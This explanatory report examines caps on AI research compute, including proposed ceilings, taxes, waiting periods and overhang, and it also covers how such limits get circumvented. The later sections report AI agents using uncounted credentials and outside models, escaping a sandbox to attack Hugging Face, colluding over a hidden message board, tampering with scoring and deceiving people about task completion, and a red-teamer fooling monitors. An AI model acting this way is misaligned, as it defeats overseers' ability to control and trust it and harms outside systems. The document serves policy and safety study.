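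TasteVal fixed the compute for experiments but not for the agents' thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting idle. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. Under a cap on all research compute, that thinking would have used part of the budget.

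TasteVal also did not fix the compute used to build the models. Its trend covers successive generations, and developers trained each one with whatever compute they had at the time. If a cap had applied to the developers too, the better experimenters might have arrived later.

### Faster progress while compute was growing

METR published two relevant analyses in November 2026, and compute wasn't fixed in either. One concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that, on a fixed set of data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word fragment rises from 37% to 47%.

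In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, with each extra unit of compute normally lowering the loss by less than the one before.

The acceleration doesn't show that software can replace compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The starting point also makes the acceleration look larger. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining. The philosopher Toby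 Ord suspects the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

METR's other analysis, of Anthropic, provides more evidence about the role of AI. METR had access to internal data from mid-August to late October. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

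These findings suggest that AI labour can speed up research when compute is growing normally, but they don't show how much of that speed-up would remain if compute were fixed. METR ruled out an increase in the growth rate of training compute, but Anthropic could have kept adding chips at its old rate throughout the year, and the extra speed from AI would have come on top of that.

The assessment can't be used to estimate r either. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If labour had risen twelvefold while the pace only doubled, the formula with a = 0.5 would give an r of about −0.8, which implies a severe bottleneck. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The polls also covered only one month late in the period, whereas the 1.9-fold figure covers a whole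 year, for most of which staff had weaker models.

METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was also assessing a company that expected to keep buying chips, and a bottleneck could still appear soon after compute stops growing.

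## What could a company or government cap, and how much time would it buy?

A government that wants to slow AI research should limit all the compute a company uses to improve its AI. A limit on individual training runs is easier to check, but it leaves about nine tenths of research compute unrestricted. Nobody knows how much time a severe limit would buy. If the limit is a fixed share of a company's chips, most of the extra time comes early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. Short delays achieve much less. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, and forecasters estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

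### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or say what form a limit should take.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, identified three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good response. It found some empirical support for the first and thought the other two were hard to measure but serious enough to justify preparation.

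In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers. Most detailed proposals therefore rely on a government to impose the same limit on every leading company.

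### Why a ceiling on single runs leaves most research free

Treaty proposals often limit the size of a training run in FLOP. For example, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some kinds of AI research. At $2 per accelerator-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of that size costs only about $2.2 million.

A limit on run size is relatively easy to check because a very large run is hard to disguise. But final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a year for research, with 10 going to its largest run and 90 to experiments. If a treaty limits each run to 5 units, the company can move the 5 it saves into experiments, which then get 95 units instead of 90.

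The company could use those experiments to make the smaller run more productive. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in less than eight months a run half the size would match the original. The treaty might slow this somewhat, since some ideas prove useful only in very large runs, but it would not restrict most of the company's search for better algorithms.

### A yearly ceiling with a tax below it

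In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero (2026) proposes a yearly ceiling, set in FLOP, on each company's total research compute. Below the ceiling, companies would pay a tax that rises with their compute use, with small users exempt. A separate ceiling on single runs would prevent a company from putting its whole allowance into one very large model. It would also take effect sooner than the yearly ceiling, because slower algorithmic progress takes time to show up in finished models.

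Calero leaves the exact figures open. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units a year, with no tax on the first 50 units, a 20% tax on the next 25 and a 100% tax on the last 25. A company that used all 100 units would pay the market price of 130. Each of the last 25 units would cost twice the market price, so the company would use them only for research it valued highly.

Calero recommends the hard ceiling for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes human control once it is capable enough. The tax is meant for harm that grows more gradually, because it makes companies drop their least valuable research first. But if the main worry is a software feedback loop, a company's most valuable research may also be its most dangerous. The tax would also restrain companies less as AI became more profitable and they became willing to pay more.

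Governments could instead let companies trade allowances, as some do for carbon emissions. Calero thinks this suits AI less well because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a FLOP is riskier at a leading AI company than at a start-up. With trading, the leading company could buy up other companies' allowances.

Another drawback of a ceiling on each company is that it restrains the leaders and lets the followers catch up. More companies would then have models near the frontier, which could make some risks worse. The followers' published research would also help the leaders, so Calero suggests a limit on the whole field might be necessary.

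Calero rejects two broader measures. A ban on new data centers would reduce the chips available to customers as well as researchers, and would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A flat tax on tokens would discourage people from using AI without directly limiting the development of stronger models. To slow job losses, Calero tentatively suggests a tax on AI use that rises with a model's capability.

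### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government could limit research indirectly by requiring companies to use most of their compute for other things. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group would apply these limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering.

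Safety research often improves capability too, so a regulator would struggle to separate the two. Publishing the results makes this less of a problem, because a company that used its safety allowance for capability research would pay the full cost of work that its competitors got for free.

But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the publication rules worked well. A 25% minimum would be a large change. Anthropic's safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the sample week in July, and the minimum would apply to all of a company's compute.

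Auditors with broad access to the company would check how it used its chips. The company would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on its customers' conversations. Otherwise, the 70% set aside for customers could still contribute to its research.

Requiring companies to use 100% of their computing power to serve customers would stop capability research entirely. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a temporary measure that a government could introduce quickly. Companies could prepare for the pause by generating training data, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

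A percentage limit allows more compute whenever a company gets more chips, unlike Calero's ceiling in FLOP. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 5%, while its total compute doubles every six months. After 20 months, the 5% share is as much compute as the 50% share was at the start.

### Why the extra time comes early

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the full automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. The model can be used to estimate when the extra time would come. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of the company's compute going to capability research. Total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it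 uses.

If the company reduces research to a smaller constant share, a milestone that would have arrived in month t₀ arrives in month t instead:

2^(t/12) = 1 + (2^(t₀/12) − 1) ÷ m

m is the square root of the ratio of the new share to the old one. Halving the share gives an m of about 0.71 and delays the final milestone by 4.1 months. The AI Futures Project's limits would cut the share from 50% to 5%, which gives an m of about 0.32. The table applies the formula to that cut. Its last column adds Gan's assumption that research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period, because the models doing it improve.

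| Stage at full speed | Length after the cut | Extra time | Share of the total capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 6 | 14.5 months | 8.5 months | About 10% |
| Months 6 to 12 | 10.2 months | 4.2 months | About 20% |
| Months 12 to 18 | 8.5 months | 2.5 months | About 70% |

The cut adds about 15 months, more than half of them in the first stage. The last stage contains most of the capability gain but is only two and a half months longer. At the start, the restricted company works at 32% of full speed. It reaches the final milestone much later, when it has many more chips, so its pace there is 76% of an unrestricted company's at the same milestone.

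The total delay would be shorter if the published safety research also advanced capability. The AI Futures Project assumes this spillover would equal another 5% of compute, and the formula then gives a delay of about 10 months.

Time gained early may be less useful because the models are less dangerous then and less able to help with safety research. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness in its proposal. It recommends measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the minimum shares, so a government could tighten the limit as models improved. Slowing development early is more useful if companies can't yet protect their models from theft, because a thief would get a weaker model.

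A waiting period would put more of the delay near the end. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. When models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest one, so the rule barely slows research. The delay is much greater when each new model is far better at research than the last. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development might accept such a rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

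### What happens when a limit ends

While a limit is in force, chips and algorithms may keep improving, which creates an overhang of unused potential. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been.

Suppose a company's compute doubles every year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The effective compute of its largest run then grows sixfold a year. A government bans new frontier runs for two years but lets the company buy chips and run small experiments. If the last run before the ban had an effective compute of 1, the company stays at 1 for two years and can then start a run at 36, the level it would have reached by then without the ban.

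The company is unlikely to catch up completely, because it would have missed two years of lessons from large runs. If its algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year during the ban, effective compute would still jump sixteenfold, to 16, with the first new run.

Calero is especially worried that such a jump would leave less time in the "critical window", the range of capabilities just before AI becomes dangerous, where preparation is most useful. Suppose the window runs from 10 to 100 on the same scale. Without a ban, the company would take about 15 months to pass through it. After the two-year ban, the company would already be inside the window when it restarted. It would leave in less than seven months if it restarted at 36, or about 12 months if it restarted at 16.

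A longer limit that allowed slow growth would do better. If a ceiling let effective compute double each year throughout the window, the company would take 40 months to get through it. Calero therefore prefers a gradual slowdown to a short pause. A pause could still be the right choice if danger appeared abruptly, or if people needed so long to prepare that slowing down wouldn't be enough.

An overhang also causes problems before the limit ends. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching the limit gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and anyone who breaks the limit gains more. The AI Futures Project worries that the collapse of an international agreement could leave large numbers of chips available for very rapid progress. Its more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put both sides' chips at risk if the agreement collapsed.

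A limit that lasts for years might reduce the overhang it creates. Slower AI progress could weaken demand for chips, and because chipmakers improve their products partly by making and selling more of them, hardware progress could slow too. If a company's compute grew by 40% a year instead of doubling every year, it would have about five times as much after five years, rather than 32 times as much.

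Calero is not confident that demand would fall that much. AI companies are already short of chips, and a company that could use fewer for research might sell the spare capacity to customers. That seems especially likely under the AI Futures Project's plan, which requires companies to give most of their compute to customers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried a much smaller slowdown. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It may extend the delay if this work isn't finished.

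Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of each measure. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

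| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | The rule stays in force throughout |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model |

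Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. But a small effect makes sense, because Anthropic's researchers could keep testing ideas during the six weeks and use the results in the postponed run, so the company might recover much of the lost time.

Outsiders also can't confirm when the run would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both dates. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic moved something.

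A large cut in all research compute would have a much greater effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that a tenfold cut would slow rapid AI self-improvement by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. In Gan's model, a tenfold cut in the research share makes the 18-month period only about 1.8 times as long. Much of the difference may come from Gan's assumption that total compute keeps doubling every six months, which steadily undoes the cut.

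*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at the growth of compute instead of its level. It measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months. This assumes that better algorithms depend on more experimental compute, which rules out a feedback loop running on software alone. If such a loop is possible, slower compute growth would delay progress less than the model predicts.

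### Should customers or researchers give up the compute?

Gan mainly asks where a company should find more compute for safety research. In the model, the company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of losing control of AI, but customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no milestone can slip by more than a year.

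If the company takes the compute from serving customers, they get less service now but better models arrive on time. If it takes the compute from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the period, when the company no longer needs its chips for capability research and might use them to serve customers.

The best choice of where to take compute from depends on whether customers could use the freed chips. If they could use all of them immediately, taking compute from customers would reduce Gan's measure of accumulated risk by 0.084 for each unit of service they gave up, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research, so the compute should come from customers. If they could use none of the freed chips, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, so researchers should give up compute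 too. The break-even point is where customers would receive 63.5% of the company's compute after the period ended.

With constant shares, the plan that takes resources from customers cuts their share to about 35% and raises safety research to about 15%. Doing more of the safety research early improves the result, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. With that change, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result from the best plan Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

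That conclusion may not apply to actual AI companies. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the better source of chips once it takes more than 64% of compute, even if customers could later use all the freed chips. It also becomes the better source if the regulator accepts much larger losses for customers, because each further cut to their share hurts them more than the last.

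These probabilities are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would increase the risk, because the company would spend longer with dangerous systems without learning enough to make up for it.

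The AI Futures Project's plan cuts compute for capability research and raises customers' share from the 45% that Gan assumes to 70%. The two approaches differ partly because Gan treats delays in getting better models as bad for customers, whereas the AI Futures Project wants progress to slow down.

### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

Slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could keep using existing AI while companies held back stronger models. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they avoid its dangers. The article adds that current AI could support years of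 innovation if companies built enough data centers to use it fully.

This is a good reply to the fear that a research limit would stop AI from being useful. It is less convincing for patients whose treatment depends on a breakthrough that only a stronger model could make. A government would have to weigh their loss from a slowdown against the reduction in risk.

Another objection is that American limits would let China take the lead. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and copy American algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

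That could give the United States about a year to slow down and speed up again if China came close. An overhang would help, because American companies would still have the chips to speed up quickly. Slowing down could even preserve more of the lead if companies used the time to improve security, since China might otherwise steal advanced models soon after American companies built them.

A year may not be enough. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If negotiations failed, it would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

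*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something they can control under an agreement. But the political obstacles to an agreement are considerable. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's November essay mentions one small step towards cooperation, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

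### Should a limit wait for evidence?

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing a limit now but applying it only if automated research crosses a threshold for serious risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move staff and chips from the riskiest research into safety work or useful applications. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve might agree on this rule, because it would impose little burden if the danger never appeared.

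Amodei also favors thresholds. He would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lifland thinks compute caps are more promising. A regulator can count chips, but deciding whether a model is safe enough takes much more judgement, and the company being regulated has a strong incentive to argue that it is.

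A threshold also needs a measurement that people trust. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested in 2026 that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August. A government that waits for the two sets of benchmarks to agree could lose several months. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone accepts that AI has passed one milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

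Some researchers doubt that AI's capabilities set the pace of its effects. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, argues that major economic and social effects will take decades, because people and organisations need time to develop applications and adopt them. In that case, a cap on research might do little to slow those effects. The essay recommends making society more resilient, and warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI could worsen ordinary problems such as inequality.

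This argument is strongest for effects such as job losses, which depend on how widely businesses use AI. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside an AI company before it releases a model. In July 2026, for example, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

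## How can a limit be circumvented?

An agent can get round a spending limit by using resources that the budget doesn't count, and a company can do so by recording its research as something else. In both cases, the actual total exceeds the limit, but the recorded total doesn't show it. Getting more research out of the same chips isn't circumvention, because it breaks no rule. Researchers have tested several defences against agents, mostly in small experiments. The defences against companies are still proposals, because no government has yet capped a company's research compute.

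### Six cents outside the budget

RSIGym checked the agent's budget at each of its services, but Meng and colleagues billed the agent's own thinking to a separate account whose login details were in the agent's workspace.

Soon after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found these details and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after, and the balance didn't change. The requests also broke the experiment's rule that the agent could learn from only one strong model, Opus 5 itself.

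A monitoring agent reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06 at list prices, and had not submitted a model. Meng and colleagues left the run out of their results.

The agent spent only six cents through the uncounted account because the monitor caught it quickly. The budget would not have stopped it even at $600. Suppose an agent would normally spend $300 of its $500 budget on having stronger models produce training data. If it moved that work to the uncounted account, it could spend the full $500 on training and testing. The project would cost $800, but the ledger would show that the agent had stayed within its limit. Anyone using the ledger to judge how much work had gone into the model would badly underestimate it and have no reason to suspect the error.

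The uncounted spending can be substantial even if the agent does nothing wrong. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that ran a post-training research project for about $11,800. Of that, $1,074 (9%) went to the agents' own thinking, which a budget like RSIGym's would not have counted.

The obvious remedy is to record everything the project uses, including the agent's thinking, in one ledger. Thinking and training can still have separate limits, as they did in RSI Arena, as long as the ledger covers every account the agent can reach. It would also help to keep the login details out of the agent's workspace, or to make them work for only one model.

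The agent should also be unable to alter the ledger. RSIGym's services already kept records that the agent couldn't alter, but these could not include requests that never reached the services.

### Other people's accounts, models and machines

An agent may also misuse an account that someone gave it for another purpose. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with a key meant for scoring answers. Other agents in that study downloaded a model that its developer had already post-trained, instead of training the base model they had received. According to Rank and colleagues, official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours. An agent that submits such a model benefits from those hours without using any of its own ten chip-hours, and a meter on its chip would show nothing unusual.

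Rank and colleagues had an AI judge look for these substitutions and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. This penalty works in a benchmark because the score is all the agent can gain, but in a company the better model would still exist afterward. A limit meant to slow capability growth therefore has to block the agent's access to outside models or count the compute used to train them.

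An agent might also get around a budget limit by running copies of itself without permission or taking over someone else's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments that no human knew about or had permitted, but could not have made them highly robust. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models escaped their isolation during security tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The controls that failed at OpenAI were meant to separate the agents from each other and from the internet. Neither METR's summary nor OpenAI's account mentions a spending limit.

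The OpenAI incident is still relevant to budgets because the agents pooled their computing power across runs that were supposed to be separate. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agent that passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board over seven days. A cap on each agent would not have prevented this kind of cooperation, even if every agent had stayed within it. A shared cap would at least have limited their total computing use, if it also counted the machines they took over.

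### Finishing the task or gathering resources?

An agent that breaks a limit may just be trying to finish its task. More worryingly, it may want money and compute for their own sake, or because they would help with almost anything it might later try to do. Most of the evidence so far suggests that agents break limits to finish their tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

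The July incident fits this pattern. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the security test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

OpenAI describes some agents that stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting login details and access that might be useful to the group. This looks more like seeking resources in general, although the group had formed to beat the test.

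The RSIGym case is harder to interpret, and Meng and colleagues don't suggest a motive. Opus 5 had only just started, so it can't have been running out of money. Its checks on the balance suggest that it was testing whether the requests were free, but 15 requests are too few to show what it would have done once it found out.

An agent's motive for breaking a limit affects which remedies are likely to work. If agents break limits to finish their tasks, it should help to state the rules clearly, avoid impossible tasks and let an agent stop or ask for more money without a penalty. These measures would do much less to restrain an agent that sought resources for their own sake, because it would still seek more after finishing its task.

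Clear rules seem to help. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed PostTrainBench's explicit rules against cheating, and in some runs the agents trained models on the test data, apparently because they took the instructions to mean that anything was acceptable for a high score. These were small experiments about cheating on tests, so they are only indirect evidence about budgets. The misuse of the scoring key in PostTrainBench suggests that a rule also has to stay in the agent's view.

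OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during the same security test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. The company is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

The finding that agents mostly want to finish their tasks may not hold for later models, because new training could change agents' motives. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that the training then reinforced the cheating.

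### Catching an agent that misuses compute

A company needs to detect evasion as well as discourage it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or using a large amount of inference to find ways around safety measures. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries.

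Developers might use monitoring, internal security and compute limits on experiments. They should also have a plan for restricting an agent's access when it does something suspicious, and for shutting it down if necessary. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, these measures should work even against agents trying to defeat them.

Clymer and colleagues want the tools in place by the time agents automate most of a company's internal research. They define this as the point where giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's software engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, a company reaches that point when agents double its productivity. Anthropic may already have reached it. Its engineers have reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high, but anything over a twofold gain would be enough.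 The recommendation is based on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues did not test how well any of the tools work.

*Aligning Autoresearch* collected 169 records of research agents that cheated, so that people could test whether monitors detect the cheating. Natural examples were scarce, so the researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the records. The median record is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. A monitor that skims a record or reads only a sample of it could easily miss the cheating.

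Checking the accounts is simpler than monitoring the agent's work as it happens, but a company needs to do both because they catch different things. Six cents of unexplained use would go unnoticed in any company's monthly bill, and a monitor that reads the agent's work has a much better chance of catching it. A large hidden training run would show up in chip usage even if the monitor missed the command that started it.

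A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing its monitors by playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Today's most advanced models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems in text that a monitor can read, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A model that could plan at length without writing anything down would be much harder to catch.

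A more basic problem in July was that OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests in question. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how significant this was.

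For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for an investigation, but the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would have spent about $25,000 in that time. Monitoring can find spending that a hard cap doesn't count, but it is too slow to replace the cap.

Isolation prevents some evasion without anyone having to notice it. In an RSIGym run without internet access, Opus 5 tried to direct test traffic to a server in its own sandbox that would have recorded the traffic, but the network rules blocked the attempt. In a broader test reported in *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attacked Harbor, an agent evaluation framework that RSIGym also uses, and found weaknesses that would let an agent cheat. They then built a stronger version called Breakwater,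 which blocked every attack they tried.

This is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, but in July its agents escaped from it by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

### How a company could hide research

A company has more ways to evade a limit than an agent does, because the company controls the records as well as the chips. The table lists four of these ways, with possible remedies. Calero and the AI Futures Project raised these problems when they proposed limits on research compute, and most of the remedies are theirs.

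| Method | Why the reported total falls | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling research as customer service | Research moves into a category that the limit exempts | Auditors, a comparison with total chip capacity, and a separate cap on single training runs |
| Splitting into several companies | Each company gets its own allowance | Adding up the compute of related companies |
| Buying data made elsewhere | Another firm's chips do the work | A ban on buying AI-generated data |
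| Preparing work before the limit begins | The work falls outside the period that counts | Counting work from an earlier date |

Labelling research as customer service would be hard to detect because models do inference both when they answer customers' questions and when they generate training data. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting a company's inference compute from its total compute and comparing the result with the research compute it reports.

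Subtracting a company's reported customer use from its total compute can reveal missing chips, but it won't necessarily reveal research reported as customer use. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and may use 100 for research. It uses 200 for research and 800 for customers, but reports 100 and 900. The reported figures add up to 1,000, so the subtraction gives 100 units of research. To find the other 100, an inspector would need separate evidence of how much customers used, such as their bills.

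Unused chip time makes the comparison harder still. In the *Athanor* project, jobs held the chips for 3,086 of the 3,315 available chip-hours, or 93%, but the chips were computing for only about 75% of the available time, partly because some sat idle until the slowest rollout in a batch finished. An inspector who compared computation with capacity would have found a quarter of the capacity unaccounted for, although nobody had hidden anything.

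Even the 7% of hours that no job used is more than the 5% of compute that the AI Futures Project would leave for capability research. *Athanor* was a small project, and a large company might waste a smaller share of its capacity. But if the permitted share is only 5%, a rough comparison could miss a company using twice that much, so inspectors would need reliable records of individual jobs.

Calero's cap on single training runs is partly a backstop against training being passed off as customer service, since a very large run is harder to disguise. The cap would be less effective against disguised experiments, which are individually smaller but together use much more of a company's research compute.

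Some work is difficult to classify, even for an honest company. A company might use the same model to help its finance department, which isn't AI research, and to write training data, which is. Calero would count any compute or paid model use that the company controls if the results benefit its research. To stop companies from choosing a measure that makes their usage look low, Calero would add up the FLOP from every activity, including failed runs.

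Splitting a company would weaken a tax as well as a ceiling. In the earlier tax example, one company that used its full 100 units paid the market price of 130. Two companies that used 50 units each would pay no tax, and they could use another 100 units between them before reaching their ceilings. Calero says a regulator would have to prevent such splits or add related companies together, but does not say how. Shared ownership is fairly easy to trace, but it would be harder to identify two separately owned companies that agree to divide up the research and exchange results.

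A company could also try to avoid a limit by paying an outside firm to run rollouts, grade them and send back the best ones. Calero's rule would count the company's spending on another firm's models, but it might not cover a finished dataset, because the company never controlled the compute that produced it. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would cover such a purchase.

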